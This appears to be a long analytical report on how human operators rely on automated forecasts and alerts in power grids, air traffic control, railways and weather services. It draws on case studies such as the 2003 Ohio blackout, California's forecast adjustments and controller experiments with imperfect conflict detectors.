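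In infrastructure, the closest match to the doctors' work is probably that of a duty meteorologist watching radar for the first signs of a dangerous storm, who also searches moving images for something that is usually absent. A grid dispatcher's work is less similar, because judging tomorrow's demand forecast depends more on reasoning about weather and customers than on spotting a shape. The doctors also performed whole examinations themselves, with and without AI, so they kept far more practice than a forecaster who only edits. The size of the Polish effect should not be applied to either job.

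People who train with automation may never acquire the skills that veterans risk losing. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published by Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic in 2026, reports an experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. Bainbridge's second generation of operators, who start their careers on the automated system, are in a similar position to the developers who had the assistant. A quiz minutes after one task can't show what a trainee dispatcher will know after two years, but harm seems more plausible among trainees than among veterans.

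Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go much further and argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities of the person doing it. They apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, and cite studies reporting weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and "intuition rust". These studies are suggestive, but they measure quite different things. One, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show whether they had become worse at catching its mistakes.

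The third premise has decent support as a risk, especially for new staff and for visual searching, but weak support as a description of what has already happened to forecasters. None of these studies tested the same forecasters or dispatchers without automation at the start and end of years of working with it. The best evidence from weather offices suggests that in 2001 forecasters still had much of the skill but weren't using it.

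### Practice without the forecast

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. The Phoenix course provided the same kind of practice for longer. It was also safe, because the regular office kept issuing the official forecasts while the trainees worked.

Before opening the software's load forecast, a grid dispatcher could spend a few minutes each day writing down an estimate of the next day's peak from the weather and the past week's demand, and later compare both with the actual peak. The estimate will usually be worse than the forecast, but this does no harm as long as the dispatcher doesn't average the two. After a year, the records would show whether the dispatcher's skill was declining. They would also give researchers the independent estimates they need to tell over-reliance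 from under-reliance.

This exercise maintains operators' forecasting skill but gives them little practice at catching a forecast that has gone wrong. Trainers can provide that practice by planting failures.

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested the method in a simulated control task with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still less thoroughly than they should have. The evidence on commission errors was weaker because few participants made one. Those who did had usually checked too little, but many others who checked too little made no commission error.

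The effect of training people with faulty automation depends on the kind of failure they experience. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some of their 24 participants with an alarm that sometimes stayed silent when there was a fault. These participants became less complacent about the alarm and made fewer omission errors. But they did not become less complacent about the aid's diagnoses, and they made as many commission errors as the others. They seem to have learned that this alarm could miss faults, not that automated systems in general need checking.

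In the later capsule experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who had seen an early failure of the same kind they faced at the end made fewer commission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, published before that experiment, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That still looks right if "prevent" means "eliminate", but it is too pessimistic as advice to a training manager, because practice on the kind of failure operators will later face seems to help.

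Adding a wrong plant to the Texas operator's list of recommended plants would train the operator for only half of the job. The trainer would also have to leave off a plant that the grid needed and see whether the operator noticed.

Planted failures may make trainees far too suspicious of the forecast. If the simulator's forecast fails on one day in five and the real one on one day in a hundred, trainees may start overriding good forecasts. The capsule experiments were poorly suited to revealing this risk, because extra checking in them had little downside except the time it took. Trainers can counter the risk by telling trainees the true failure rate and by including days on which the forecast looked absurd but turned out to be correct.

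## Evidence from electricity grids

Most of the evidence on reliance so far has come from laboratories, sales departments and weather offices. Grid control rooms provide two records of operators at work. In Ohio in 2003, operators trusted an alarm system that had stopped working, and in California operators routinely change the forecast they are given.

### What grid operators see, and how long they have

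Besides forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, grid operators use contingency analysis, which forecasts what would happen if equipment failed. The software first estimates voltages and power flows across the grid from the available measurements. It then simulates the loss of one line or plant at a time and lists the equipment that would overload. Operators try to keep the grid able to survive any single loss. Under the North American rules in force in 2003, they had 30 minutes after a loss to make the grid able to survive another.

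Some newer software also recommends what to do. GridOptions, which the Dutch grid company TenneT uses in its control room, proposes ways to reconfigure substations so that lines don't overload in the next 24 hours. It leaves operators in full control of the decision, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

Grid operators have less time to check a forecast as it becomes more reliable. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) describe this trade-off in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, after listening to TenneT operators think aloud at work. A day ahead, operators have time to compare plans, but the weather forecasts may differ on which lines will be congested. Close to real time, operators know where the problem is but have to solve it quickly.

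Svensson (2025) explains in *Being in Control* that Nordic grid companies are moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods. They are also automating the activation of some reserve power, which operators have mostly arranged by telephone.

### Ohio, 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a failure that began on the lines of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power. The day was hot but not exceptional, and FirstEnergy's demand peaked at 12,165 megawatts, below its record of 13,299. Several Midwestern operators had underestimated demand all week, but investigators later calculated that at 15:05 the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 simulated failures.

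FirstEnergy's alarm software froze shortly after 14:14 and produced no more alarms, and nothing alerted the operators to the failure. The rest of the control system went on collecting mostly accurate data, but the operators would have had to search many separate displays to use it, and they did not know they needed to.

The computer running the alarms failed at 14:41, and its backup failed at 14:54. Each failure triggered an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the main machine by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. They did not tell the control-room operators about the failures or ask whether the alarms were working again.

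Meanwhile, three major lines short-circuited on overgrown trees and disconnected. Harding–Chamberlin disconnected at 15:05, while carrying only 44% of its rated load, and Hanna–Juniper at 15:32. Star–South Canton disconnected and reconnected at 14:27, then disconnected permanently at 15:41. Investigators used telephone recordings to work out what FirstEnergy's operators heard and how they interpreted it.

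| Time | What callers reported | What FirstEnergy's operators concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, had seen Star–South Canton disconnect and reconnect | They had seen nothing at their end |
| 15:19 | AEP had confirmation from equipment at its substation | They had no alarms, so they saw no problem |
| 15:35 to 15:46 | Staff at two power stations saw voltage spikes, and one station was close to shutting down | The fault was on local distribution lines or someone else's grid |
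| 15:36 | MISO, the regional coordinator, warned of an overload if Hanna–Juniper failed, which it already had | FirstEnergy said it then found Harding–Chamberlin out of service, but investigators found no record of this |
| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew had seen a tree short-circuit a line, but named the wrong line | The line they named was still carrying power, which added to the confusion |
| 15:45 | AEP said more lines were overloaded | They recognised that Star–South Canton was out |
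| 15:56 | PJM, AEP's coordinator, thought another FirstEnergy line, Sammis–Star, was overloaded | "AEP must have lost some major stuff" |

At 15:42 on August 14, 2003, 88 minutes after the last alarm, an operator told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating. NERC, the body that set the grid's reliability rules, puts the delay at more than 90 minutes in its final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. Nobody tried it, and the Sammis–Star line failed at 16:06. The blackout spread from there.

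### Was it automation bias?

In the 15:19 call, the operator dismissed a person's report of the problem because the alarm system had raised no alarm, which is a clear case of an omission error.

Whether this was also automation bias depends on how much weight the lack of an alarm deserved as evidence. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarms have failed unnoticed, and that true reports of a disconnected line are 50 times as common as false ones. If a neighbouring utility reports a disconnection and no alarm has sounded, either the report is false or the alarms have failed. The odds that the alarms have failed are then about 50 to 1,000, or a 5% chance. On these invented but moderate figures, it was reasonable at 14:32 to think AEP was probably mistaken.

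By 15:19, the chance that FirstEnergy's alarms had failed had risen to about 50%, if confirmation from the substation was 20 times as likely for a real disconnection as for a false report. The alarm software had also failed before, which should have made the operators quicker to suspect another failure.

Checking the displays would have taken little effort. At 15:19 they would have shown the Star–South Canton line as connected, because it had reconnected, but a search should have turned up the Harding–Chamberlin line, which had been out for 14 minutes. Star–South Canton failed for good 22 minutes later. Investigators' simulations suggest that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand within those 22 minutes would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service.

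This calculation assumes that one person had all the clues, and apparently nobody did. The operator responsible for voltages sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines. Each kept a handwritten log, and they rarely passed on what callers had told them. The computer staff knew that the servers had failed but did not learn until 15:42 that the alarms had failed too. Control-room staff can miss a failure in this way even if each of them trusts the automation exactly as much as their own evidence warrants.

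Some of the day's mistakes were close to the opposite of automation bias, because people trusted a colleague's word over what their equipment indicated. After FirstEnergy denied that anything was wrong, AEP's staff dismissed their own correct instrument readings as a "fluke". At MISO, the contingency analysis was not working because the model included a line in southern Ohio that had disconnected. When an engineer suggested this at 15:09, a MISO operator said that the line was in service, and the engineer spent about 20 more minutes trying to make the software work on that assumption.

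MISO's contingency analysis had originally stopped because an analyst switched off its automatic five-minute cycle to fix an error. After fixing it, the analyst went to lunch and forgot to switch the cycle back on.

Automation bias also can't explain what happened after 15:42, when FirstEnergy's operators knew their computers were faulty. At 15:56 they still attributed the trouble to AEP's grid. The company had not given them simulator training for emergencies. It also did not routinely run contingency analysis, so they had no recent forecast of what the next failure would do.

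Automation bias therefore describes the 15:19 call fairly well but doesn't adequately explain the blackout. A company that blamed the blackout on automation bias might have trained its operators on when to trust computers, but it would still have had an alarm system that could fail silently, computer staff who didn't talk to the control room, and trees growing into its lines.

The case gives the first premise limited support, because alarms report current conditions and forecasts predict future ones. In Ohio, people outside the control room could see what was happening and phone the operators. Nobody can observe tomorrow evening's demand in advance, so an operator who relies on a bad forecast may get much less help than FirstEnergy's operators did.

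### California's adjusted forecasts

Operators at CAISO, the California grid operator, can raise or lower the automated demand forecast before the real-time market software uses it. The software then schedules power plants to meet the adjusted forecast. According to CAISO's market monitor, these adjustments account for errors in the model and create spare capacity that can increase its output quickly.

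The adjustments grew sharply in 2017 during the morning and evening hours when demand net of wind and solar output changes fastest. The software runs several times for the same period, once about an hour ahead and then for 15-minute and 5-minute intervals, and operators can enter a different adjustment for each run. The table shows the highest hourly average adjustments, in megawatts.

| Market run and time of day | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
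| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hour-ahead and 15-minute, evening | About 1,800 | About 1,800 | About 1,400 |
| Hour-ahead and 15-minute, morning | Lowest of the three years | About 70 (possibly a misprint) | About 770 |
| 5-minute, 6 to 7 p.m. | Similar to 2025 | Similar to 2025 | About 430 |

The morning figure for 2024 looks doubtful because it implies an elevenfold rise that the monitor doesn't comment on. An increase *of* about 70 megawatts, rather than *from* 70, would make more sense.

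The monitor does not explain why the evening adjustments fell. It mentions that CAISO has made reducing market adjustments a priority over the last few years, which may be the main reason. But a general effort to adjust less would not explain why the morning adjustments rose.

CAISO may also have started buying more of its spare capacity a day earlier. When a plant's market revenue doesn't cover its accepted bids, CAISO pays the difference. In 2025 these payments rose 72%, to $47.4 million, for plants committed in the extra run that follows the day-ahead market, and fell about 27%, to $55.7 million, in the real-time market. That is what one would expect if operators had less need to pad the forecast on the day. It is only a guess, though, since the monitor does not connect the two and fuel prices or plant breakdowns could also have changed the payments.

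### Distrust, insurance or correction?

An operator might raise a forecast out of distrust, to guard against a costly shortfall, or to correct a known gap in the model. Comparing the adjustments across market runs helps distinguish these reasons. An operator who simply thought the forecast for 7 p.m. was 1,400 megawatts too low would presumably add 1,400 in every run. CAISO's operators add about 1,400 in the earlier runs but only 430 in the last one.

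Insurance explains this pattern well. The extra 970 megawatts in the earlier runs gets plants and imports ready, and removing it from the 5-minute run keeps the software from ordering power that nobody needs. The 5-minute run also uses a newer forecast that may need less correction, which could explain some of the gap.

The remaining 430 megawatts looks more like a correction. Operators have added a similar amount at the same time of day for three years, which suggests they know the model leaves something out, although an unreviewed habit would look the same in the records. If it is a correction, CAISO would do better to fix the model than to have operators add the difference by hand every evening.

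Most neighbouring grids in the same western real-time market as CAISO adjust the forecast more in the 5-minute run than in the 15-minute run. CAISO's operators make unusually large and frequent adjustments in the 15-minute run. The market software alone therefore doesn't explain their behaviour, but California's large solar output, which disappears every evening, might.

The monitor reports the size of the adjustments and their effect on prices, but not whether they made the forecast more accurate. Accuracy would be the wrong test for adjustments made as insurance against a shortage. If an operator raises a forecast of 40,000 megawatts to 41,400 and actual demand is 40,200, the error grows from 200 megawatts to 1,200. The decision may still have been sensible, just as closing a road can be sensible when the chance of a flood is 10%. To judge such adjustments, CAISO would need to compare what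 the spare capacity cost with how often it prevented a shortage.

The monitor finds that the evening adjustments contribute to higher prices in the 15-minute market than in the 5-minute one. Padding the forecast also combines a prediction with a safety margin, so nobody who sees 41,400 can tell how much demand the operator expects. CAISO has a separate market product for buying flexible capacity, which can provide a margin without changing the forecast.

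The California record is clearly evidence against the idea that operators passively accept the software's forecasts. It is weaker evidence that they rely on the forecasts too little, because most of the evening adjustment seems to be a safety margin. It is also weak evidence that they check the forecasts carefully, because an operator who adds 1,400 megawatts every evening may look at the forecast no more closely than one who adds nothing.

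CAISO's operators seem to intervene more when conditions are bad, which would count against the wider argument that oversight is weakest in severe events. Midday adjustments of 2,500 megawatts or more came mainly on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar output was unusually low, and most of the evening outliers came during a record-breaking heatwave in late May. But low solar output and heatwaves are easy to notice, whereas the dispatchers in Ohio thought they were having an ordinary summer afternoon.

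### Tests of recommendation tools

Researchers have started to study how grid operators use AI tools that recommend actions. In the four studies below, they measured usability, performance, trust or attitudes, or asked operators how they work. None of the studies measured over-reliance.

The largest test of a working tool is TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions, which offers several plans, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) justify this design in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* by stating that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but they did not test whether it does.

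All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in the control room, one at a time. Each worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding overloaded lines. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. The average trust score was 69 out of 100.

Three of the eight then used the tool freely and gave it 92 out of 100 for usability and the lowest possible score for workload. The researchers had picked two of the three for doing very well on the earlier tasks, so these ratings may be too favorable. The low workload also makes the test a poor guide to a busy shift, since people in the 1993 flight simulation missed failures mainly when they had other tasks.

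Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that GridOptions never recommended a poor plan in the test situations, so operators had no chance to follow or reject bad advice. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing and see exactly which switches to operate, because they already knew. This is efficient for an experienced operator, but it could also lead someone to miss a wrong switch in a plan that looks familiar.

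Offering several plans may help operators weigh trade-offs, such as safety against simplicity, but it gives much less protection against a bad forecast. If the wind forecast is wrong, every plan may be designed for the wrong conditions, and comparing the plans won't reveal the error.

Koster and colleagues propose a redesign that partly addresses this. A day ahead, operators would see several congestion forecasts and could have the software test a plan made for one forecast against another. During the day they would build up a set of plans for different conditions, and in real time the software would quickly find a single plan within limits the operator sets. The proposal is based on two sessions in TenneT's control room with an unstated number of operators, and the paper reports no test of the new interface. Testing is most important for the real-time mode, which gives operators the least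 time to notice that a plan is wrong.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States tested a neural network that recommends responses to problems found by contingency analysis. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot with one participant, a research engineer who had worked for several power utilities. He solved six scenarios in a simulated control room, each once with the tool and once without.

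The operator often ignored the tool's recommendations and relied on the operations manual and his own experience. He was slightly faster without the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool identified equipment by number, whereas operators use substation names, and it recommended actions that differed from normal practice. It was also an early prototype, so his distrust may have been entirely justified.

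This looks like under-reliance, but the published results do not show whether the recommendations the engineer ignored were better than his own solutions. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), a companion paper, describes a score that adds up how far each piece of equipment is outside its operating limits. Running each ignored recommendation through the simulator and comparing its score with the engineer's would show which solution was better for the grid.

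Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators for *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*. The operators regarded automation as essential because the grid now needs more active balancing. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, and past experience with outdated systems and too many tools had made some of them hesitant. The survey measured attitudes, which can differ from behaviour, as they did among the students in the 1999 flight simulation.

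A direct test of over-reliance would have operators write down their own plan before seeing a recommendation that is sometimes poor. It would also need more people or many more cases than these studies had. Even if TenneT had shown each of its eight operators one bad plan and all eight had rejected it, similar operators could still follow such plans up to about 31% of the time, because at that rate all eight would reject the plan about one time in 20.

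## Evidence from air traffic and rail control

Researchers have tested what air traffic controllers do when a tool that is usually right gives them bad advice, which none of the grid studies tested with grid operators. They have also used radar records to see how controllers respond to real alerts.

### How a conflict detector looks ahead

En-route controllers in the United States normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), their short-term warning, Conflict Alert, projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two to three minutes ahead, and their flight-plan tool, Conflict Probe, checks for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead.

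Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute, on paths that cross at right angles. The first is 40 miles from the crossing and the second is 46. Let *r* be the position of the second aircraft relative to the first, and *v* its relative velocity. The aircraft are closest at time *t* = −(*r*·*v*)/|*v*|². Here *t* is 5.4 minutes, when the aircraft will be 4.2 miles apart, so the program predicts a conflict. If a headwind slows the second aircraft by 3%, they will pass 5.2 miles apart and there is no conflict.

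The same 3% error puts an aircraft about half a mile from its predicted position after 2 minutes and nearly 5 miles from it after 20. Designers can allow for this by setting the alert threshold for the predicted distance between two aircraft somewhat above 5 miles. Suppose the error in that distance has a standard deviation of 2 miles. With a threshold of 5 miles, the program misses about 31% of pairs that will pass 4 miles apart. Raising the threshold to 8 miles cuts this to about 2%, but increases false alerts for harmless pairs that will pass 7 miles apart from 16% to 69%. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better prediction of the flight path can reduce both.

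Rein and colleagues analysed FAA tests of Conflict Probe on recorded traffic. Controllers resolve most real conflicts before they happen, so the FAA's analysts had shifted some flights in time to create conflicts. They counted an alert that came too late as a miss.

| Test | Conflicts caught in time | Harmless encounters that set off an alert | Alerts that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
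| Washington, existing versions | 92% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Washington, enhanced versions | 91% | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| Chicago, all flights | 94% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| Chicago, without flights well off their routes | 99% | 5.3% | 24.5% |

Each Washington figure is the best from several runs. The test covered about 17,000 encounters, or pairs of aircraft that came within 25 miles and 4,000 feet, and the percentages imply that only about 1% of them were conflicts. The existing software would therefore have caught about 156 of 170 conflicts and raised nearly 1,400 false alerts, or about nine for every correct one. The best enhanced version cut the ratio to about four to one. These ratios depend on how many conflicts the analysts created, so they may not match those on an ordinary working day.

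At least part of the Chicago improvement comes from leaving out aircraft that were well off their routes. The analysts excluded them because the probe was predicting a path they were no longer flying. But thunderstorms send many aircraft off their routes at once, so false alerts may be most common when controllers are busiest. That would fit the premise that forecasts do worst in severe conditions.

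### Controllers with an imperfect aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran two experiments with experienced controllers. The experiments simulated "free flight", a proposed arrangement in which pilots would share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart. Controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with a reliable conflict-detection aid. In the second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

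The first premise depends on this comparison, which shows that the conflict was not simply too hard to see. The comparison covers only one conflict, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

An aid can have this effect and still be worth using. Suppose controllers detect 90% of conflicts without the aid, and with it they detect 99% of the conflicts it reports and 60% of those it misses. They would then detect more conflicts with the aid as long as it missed fewer than about 23% of them. If it missed 8%, as the Washington software did, they would detect about 96%. The calculation assumes that the conflicts the aid misses are no more dangerous than the rest.

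*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but that their performance dropped significantly when the automation was imperfect. Performance seemed to drop further when the automation missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, but the difference was marginal.

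The same researchers' 2010 experiment with certified controllers supports the same conclusion. Rein and colleagues converted its results into standard deviations to compare them with other studies. One aid caught two-thirds of conflicts and never raised a false alarm. Controllers did 0.07 standard deviations better with it than with no aid, which is practically no difference. Another aid caught every conflict, but a quarter of its alerts were false. Controllers did 0.49 standard deviations better with it than with no aid, a moderate and statistically significant gain.

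For these controllers, misses, but not false alarms, cancelled out the benefit of the aid. This does not hold in every setting. In a flight simulation that Dixon, Wickens and McCarley ran with students, an aid that raised an alert on 80% of harmless events left participants more than two standard deviations worse off than having no aid. An aid that missed most of the real events did less damage.

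Engineers often cite a rule that automation less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. It comes from Wickens and Dixon, who pooled earlier experiments in 2007. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies and put the break-even point at 65%, but with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies, both from the same research group, found that automation did any harm, and without them a break-even point could not be calculated.

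The rule is also hard to apply to a conflict detector, because the detector's reliability depends on how many harmless pairs of aircraft are counted. The existing Washington software was 92% reliable if every harmless pair that triggered no alert counted as a success, and 10% reliable if none did. Many of those pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them, so the useful figure is somewhere in between. A manager who reads that a detector is "92% reliable" should ask which harmless pairs the figure includes.

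Controllers generally thought the probe raised too many false alerts. The FAA displayed it only at the assistant's position, which a controller working alone in heavy traffic rarely looks at, and the agency worried that moving it to the main radar screen would distract controllers. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, tested the move with eight controllers over 12 sessions each. A technical fault made the probe less reliable than intended in many of the sessions.

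The controllers used the probe only when it was on the radar screen, and it improved their performance there despite the fault. They found the many yellow alerts for near-conflicts distracting, and Willems and colleagues concluded that a display with only red alerts would probably help. With eight participants, the study cannot rule out rare but serious mistakes, though it is evidence that an unreliable forecast does not always make experts perform worse.

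### Conflict alerts in real traffic

People who hear enough false alarms may start to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this effect in radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. For each alert, they recorded whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, how long this took, and whether the aircraft came too close to each other.

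Wickens and colleagues found no sign of a cry-wolf effect, although 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts, respond to them more slowly or let more aircraft come too close to each other. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

That last result may explain the others, because controllers who have already seen a conflict and turned one of the aircraft don't need the alert and have little reason to care how often it is wrong. The study therefore shows that these controllers were not waiting for the software, but it is weaker evidence of how people would treat alerts they depended on. It also compared only five facilities, too few to detect a modest effect.

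Estimates of how many alerts are useless vary with the definition. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. This method could hide a cry-wolf effect, because it might count a true alert as a nuisance if a controller wrongly ignored it.

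*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace. Experts judged 313 of them to be false, whereas alerts at the American facilities were slightly more likely to be true than false. The American result therefore can't be assumed to hold in the West African airspace.

Even so, a controller there should look at every alert. They came about once a day, and a few seconds of attention is trivial compared with a collision. But it is hard to keep looking properly after months in which nearly every alert has been false. As the students in the space-capsule simulator showed, someone can open a reading and still not take it in.

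The field records and the experiments mostly cover different situations. Wickens and colleagues studied what controllers do when an alert sounds, while Metzger and Parasuraman studied what they do when an alert should have sounded but didn't. Radar records are a poor way to study these silent failures because the software rarely misses a conflict entirely. Researchers have to plant the failures in a simulator, where they are bound to be more frequent than at work.

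### Automatic route setting on British railways

British signallers have worked with decision-making software for decades. According to *Impact of automation* (Balfe et al.), computer screens arrived in British signalling in the 1980s and made Automatic Route Setting (ARS) possible. ARS uses the timetable to predict where each train will go and sets its route through the junctions ahead. When trains run late, ARS decides which should go first.

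ARS acts unless the signaller stops it, so British signallers are on the loop and, unlike the German dispatchers, follow the software by doing nothing. ARS doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers have to anticipate this from experience. If they disagree, they can set a different route first or switch ARS off for one stretch of track. They rarely switch it off completely except in extreme disruption.

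Balfe et al. compared three levels of signalling automation in an experiment. Signallers reported less workload as the level of automation rose, both in normal running and during disruption.

*Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) reports observations of 21 signallers, three of whom were observed twice, at work in four signalling centres. Each had used ARS for at least five years. An observer sat with them from 4:30 to 6 p.m. and recorded their activity every five seconds.

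| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time (chatting, reading, making tea) | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

No signaller stopped watching for long. The longest absence from a workstation was just under three minutes, and the longest quiet spell at the desk was a little over four and a half. Just over half of the monitoring was passive, with the signaller leaning back from the screens. Signallers often intervened straight after a passive spell, so they must have been taking in at least some of what they saw. Being observed may have made them more attentive than usual.

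The signallers differed widely even at the same workstation with the same timetable, and Balfe and colleagues put this down mainly to the individual. But one signaller they observed twice at the same workstation, with trains running smoothly both times, intervened far more on one occasion than on the other, which makes that explanation less certain.

After each session, the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted it, understood how it worked and knew why it made its decisions. Understanding had the strongest link with how the signallers used the system, whereas in laboratory experiments reliability usually has the strongest link with trust. Perhaps this is because a safety-critical system has to be reliable before anyone installs it.

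But signallers can wrongly believe that they understand a system. Those who intervened least were also more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information about its planned actions, although it gives none. They were also more likely to feel certain that ARS would cope with a situation even when they had no reason to expect it to. This looks more like faith than understanding, though "more likely to agree" could just mean that they disagreed less strongly.

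These comparisons are fragile because they involve groups of five to eight people. The researchers compared answers to 19 statements across three kinds of activity, which makes 57 tests, and about three would be significant by chance. They found nine, so some of the links are probably real, but it is impossible to tell which.

Balfe and colleagues' study gives mixed evidence on whether reliance reduces checking. Signallers who monitored a lot expressed no less trust than those who monitored little. But signallers with more quiet time, which mostly replaced monitoring, were more confident that ARS was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. The study also didn't score the interventions, so a signaller who rarely intervened may have been overlooking bad decisions or sensibly leaving good ones alone.

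### AI4REALNET and other recent work

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, an official summary of the project's work up to September 2025, lists tools, simulators and software agents. The researchers showed that their framework could run in all three sectors. They also report that one agent trained to imitate good decisions beat several that learned by trial and error.

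Those results concern the software. For its human users, the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with procedures for measuring trust and workload, but the summary includes no measurements of dispatchers or controllers using the tools. The phrase "augments human capability" in the summary is therefore an aim rather than a reported result.

Planned tools would do more than alert operators to conflicts. Mussi and colleagues describe railway software that would reschedule trains by itself while supervisors review its performance, and a version in which dispatchers and software would both propose plans and check each other's. In air traffic control, software would predict when a supervisor should split a busy sector of airspace or merge two quiet ones. Supervisors now make this decision using information scattered across several systems. *Toward a Holistic Framework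 for Human-AI Collaboration in Safety-Critical Systems* (Bessa, Leyli-Abadi and colleagues, 2026) sets out design principles for such tools, but these principles are not evidence that operators will catch the tools' mistakes.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the project, came closer to testing this. Twenty professional controllers took part in a 24-minute simulation, though data from three were lost to technical problems. For eight minutes the controllers had advanced automation, including a program that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds. For the next eight they had only today's tools. Then the automation returned with faults, and sometimes marked a conflict as handled when it had done nothing.

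That is an excellent test of complacency, but the researchers wanted to link brain activity to performance, and their measure of performance is of little use for that. Every minute, the controllers rated their satisfaction with their own work. The researchers divided an expert's rating by the controller's own rating, then by the time the controller took to answer. If the expert gives two equally quick controllers a 3, the one who rates himself 3 scores a third as much as the one who rates himself 1. The score doesn't include how many of the falsely marked conflicts each controller caught.

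De Rooij (2025), in a doctoral thesis at Delft, found that controllers mostly ignored software suggestions about which flights to hand over to automation. This could be under-reliance, or the controllers' choices may have been better justified than the software's suggestions.

### Experienced controllers and students

Experienced operators are also susceptible to automation bias. Like the students in the 1999 flight simulation, Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers were worse at spotting a problem when their aid failed than when they had no aid. An imperfect aid may even harm experts more because, as Rein and colleagues point out, controllers already perform well unaided, so the aid has less room to improve their work and can disrupt more of it.

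The size of the effect is much less certain for controllers than for students, because researchers can recruit far more students. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, for example, used 204 undergraduates in a simplified air traffic task, while the FAA's test used eight controllers. None of these experiments gave students and professionals the same task and the same failures, so it is unclear how much experience would reduce the students' error rate (41% of unannounced events).

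The work also differs. The students in the flight simulation had just learned their task, and many let the aid find events. Controllers at the American facilities were already following the traffic and often acted before the alert. The two people at a sector also have different displays and duties, while both students in a pair had to watch everything.

Controllers may lose some of this advantage as forecasts reach further ahead. An alert two minutes before a conflict usually comes after the controller has had time to look at the aircraft and form a view. A probe that reports conflicts 20 minutes ahead, or software that proposes a complete new plan for the trains, will often produce an answer before the controller has formed one. The controller then starts from that answer, as the students did.

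## Evidence from weather, flood and tsunami warning

Weather services archive both their forecasts and the weather that followed, so their records offer the best test of the fourth premise, that forecasts fail most in rare, severe events. An operator also needs to know whether the model that does best on ordinary days is still best on the worst days.

### Records outside the training data

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares how well the two kinds of model forecast record-breaking weather. The team, led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Geneva, divided the world's land outside Antarctica into about 244,000 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. Anything beyond those limits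 in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

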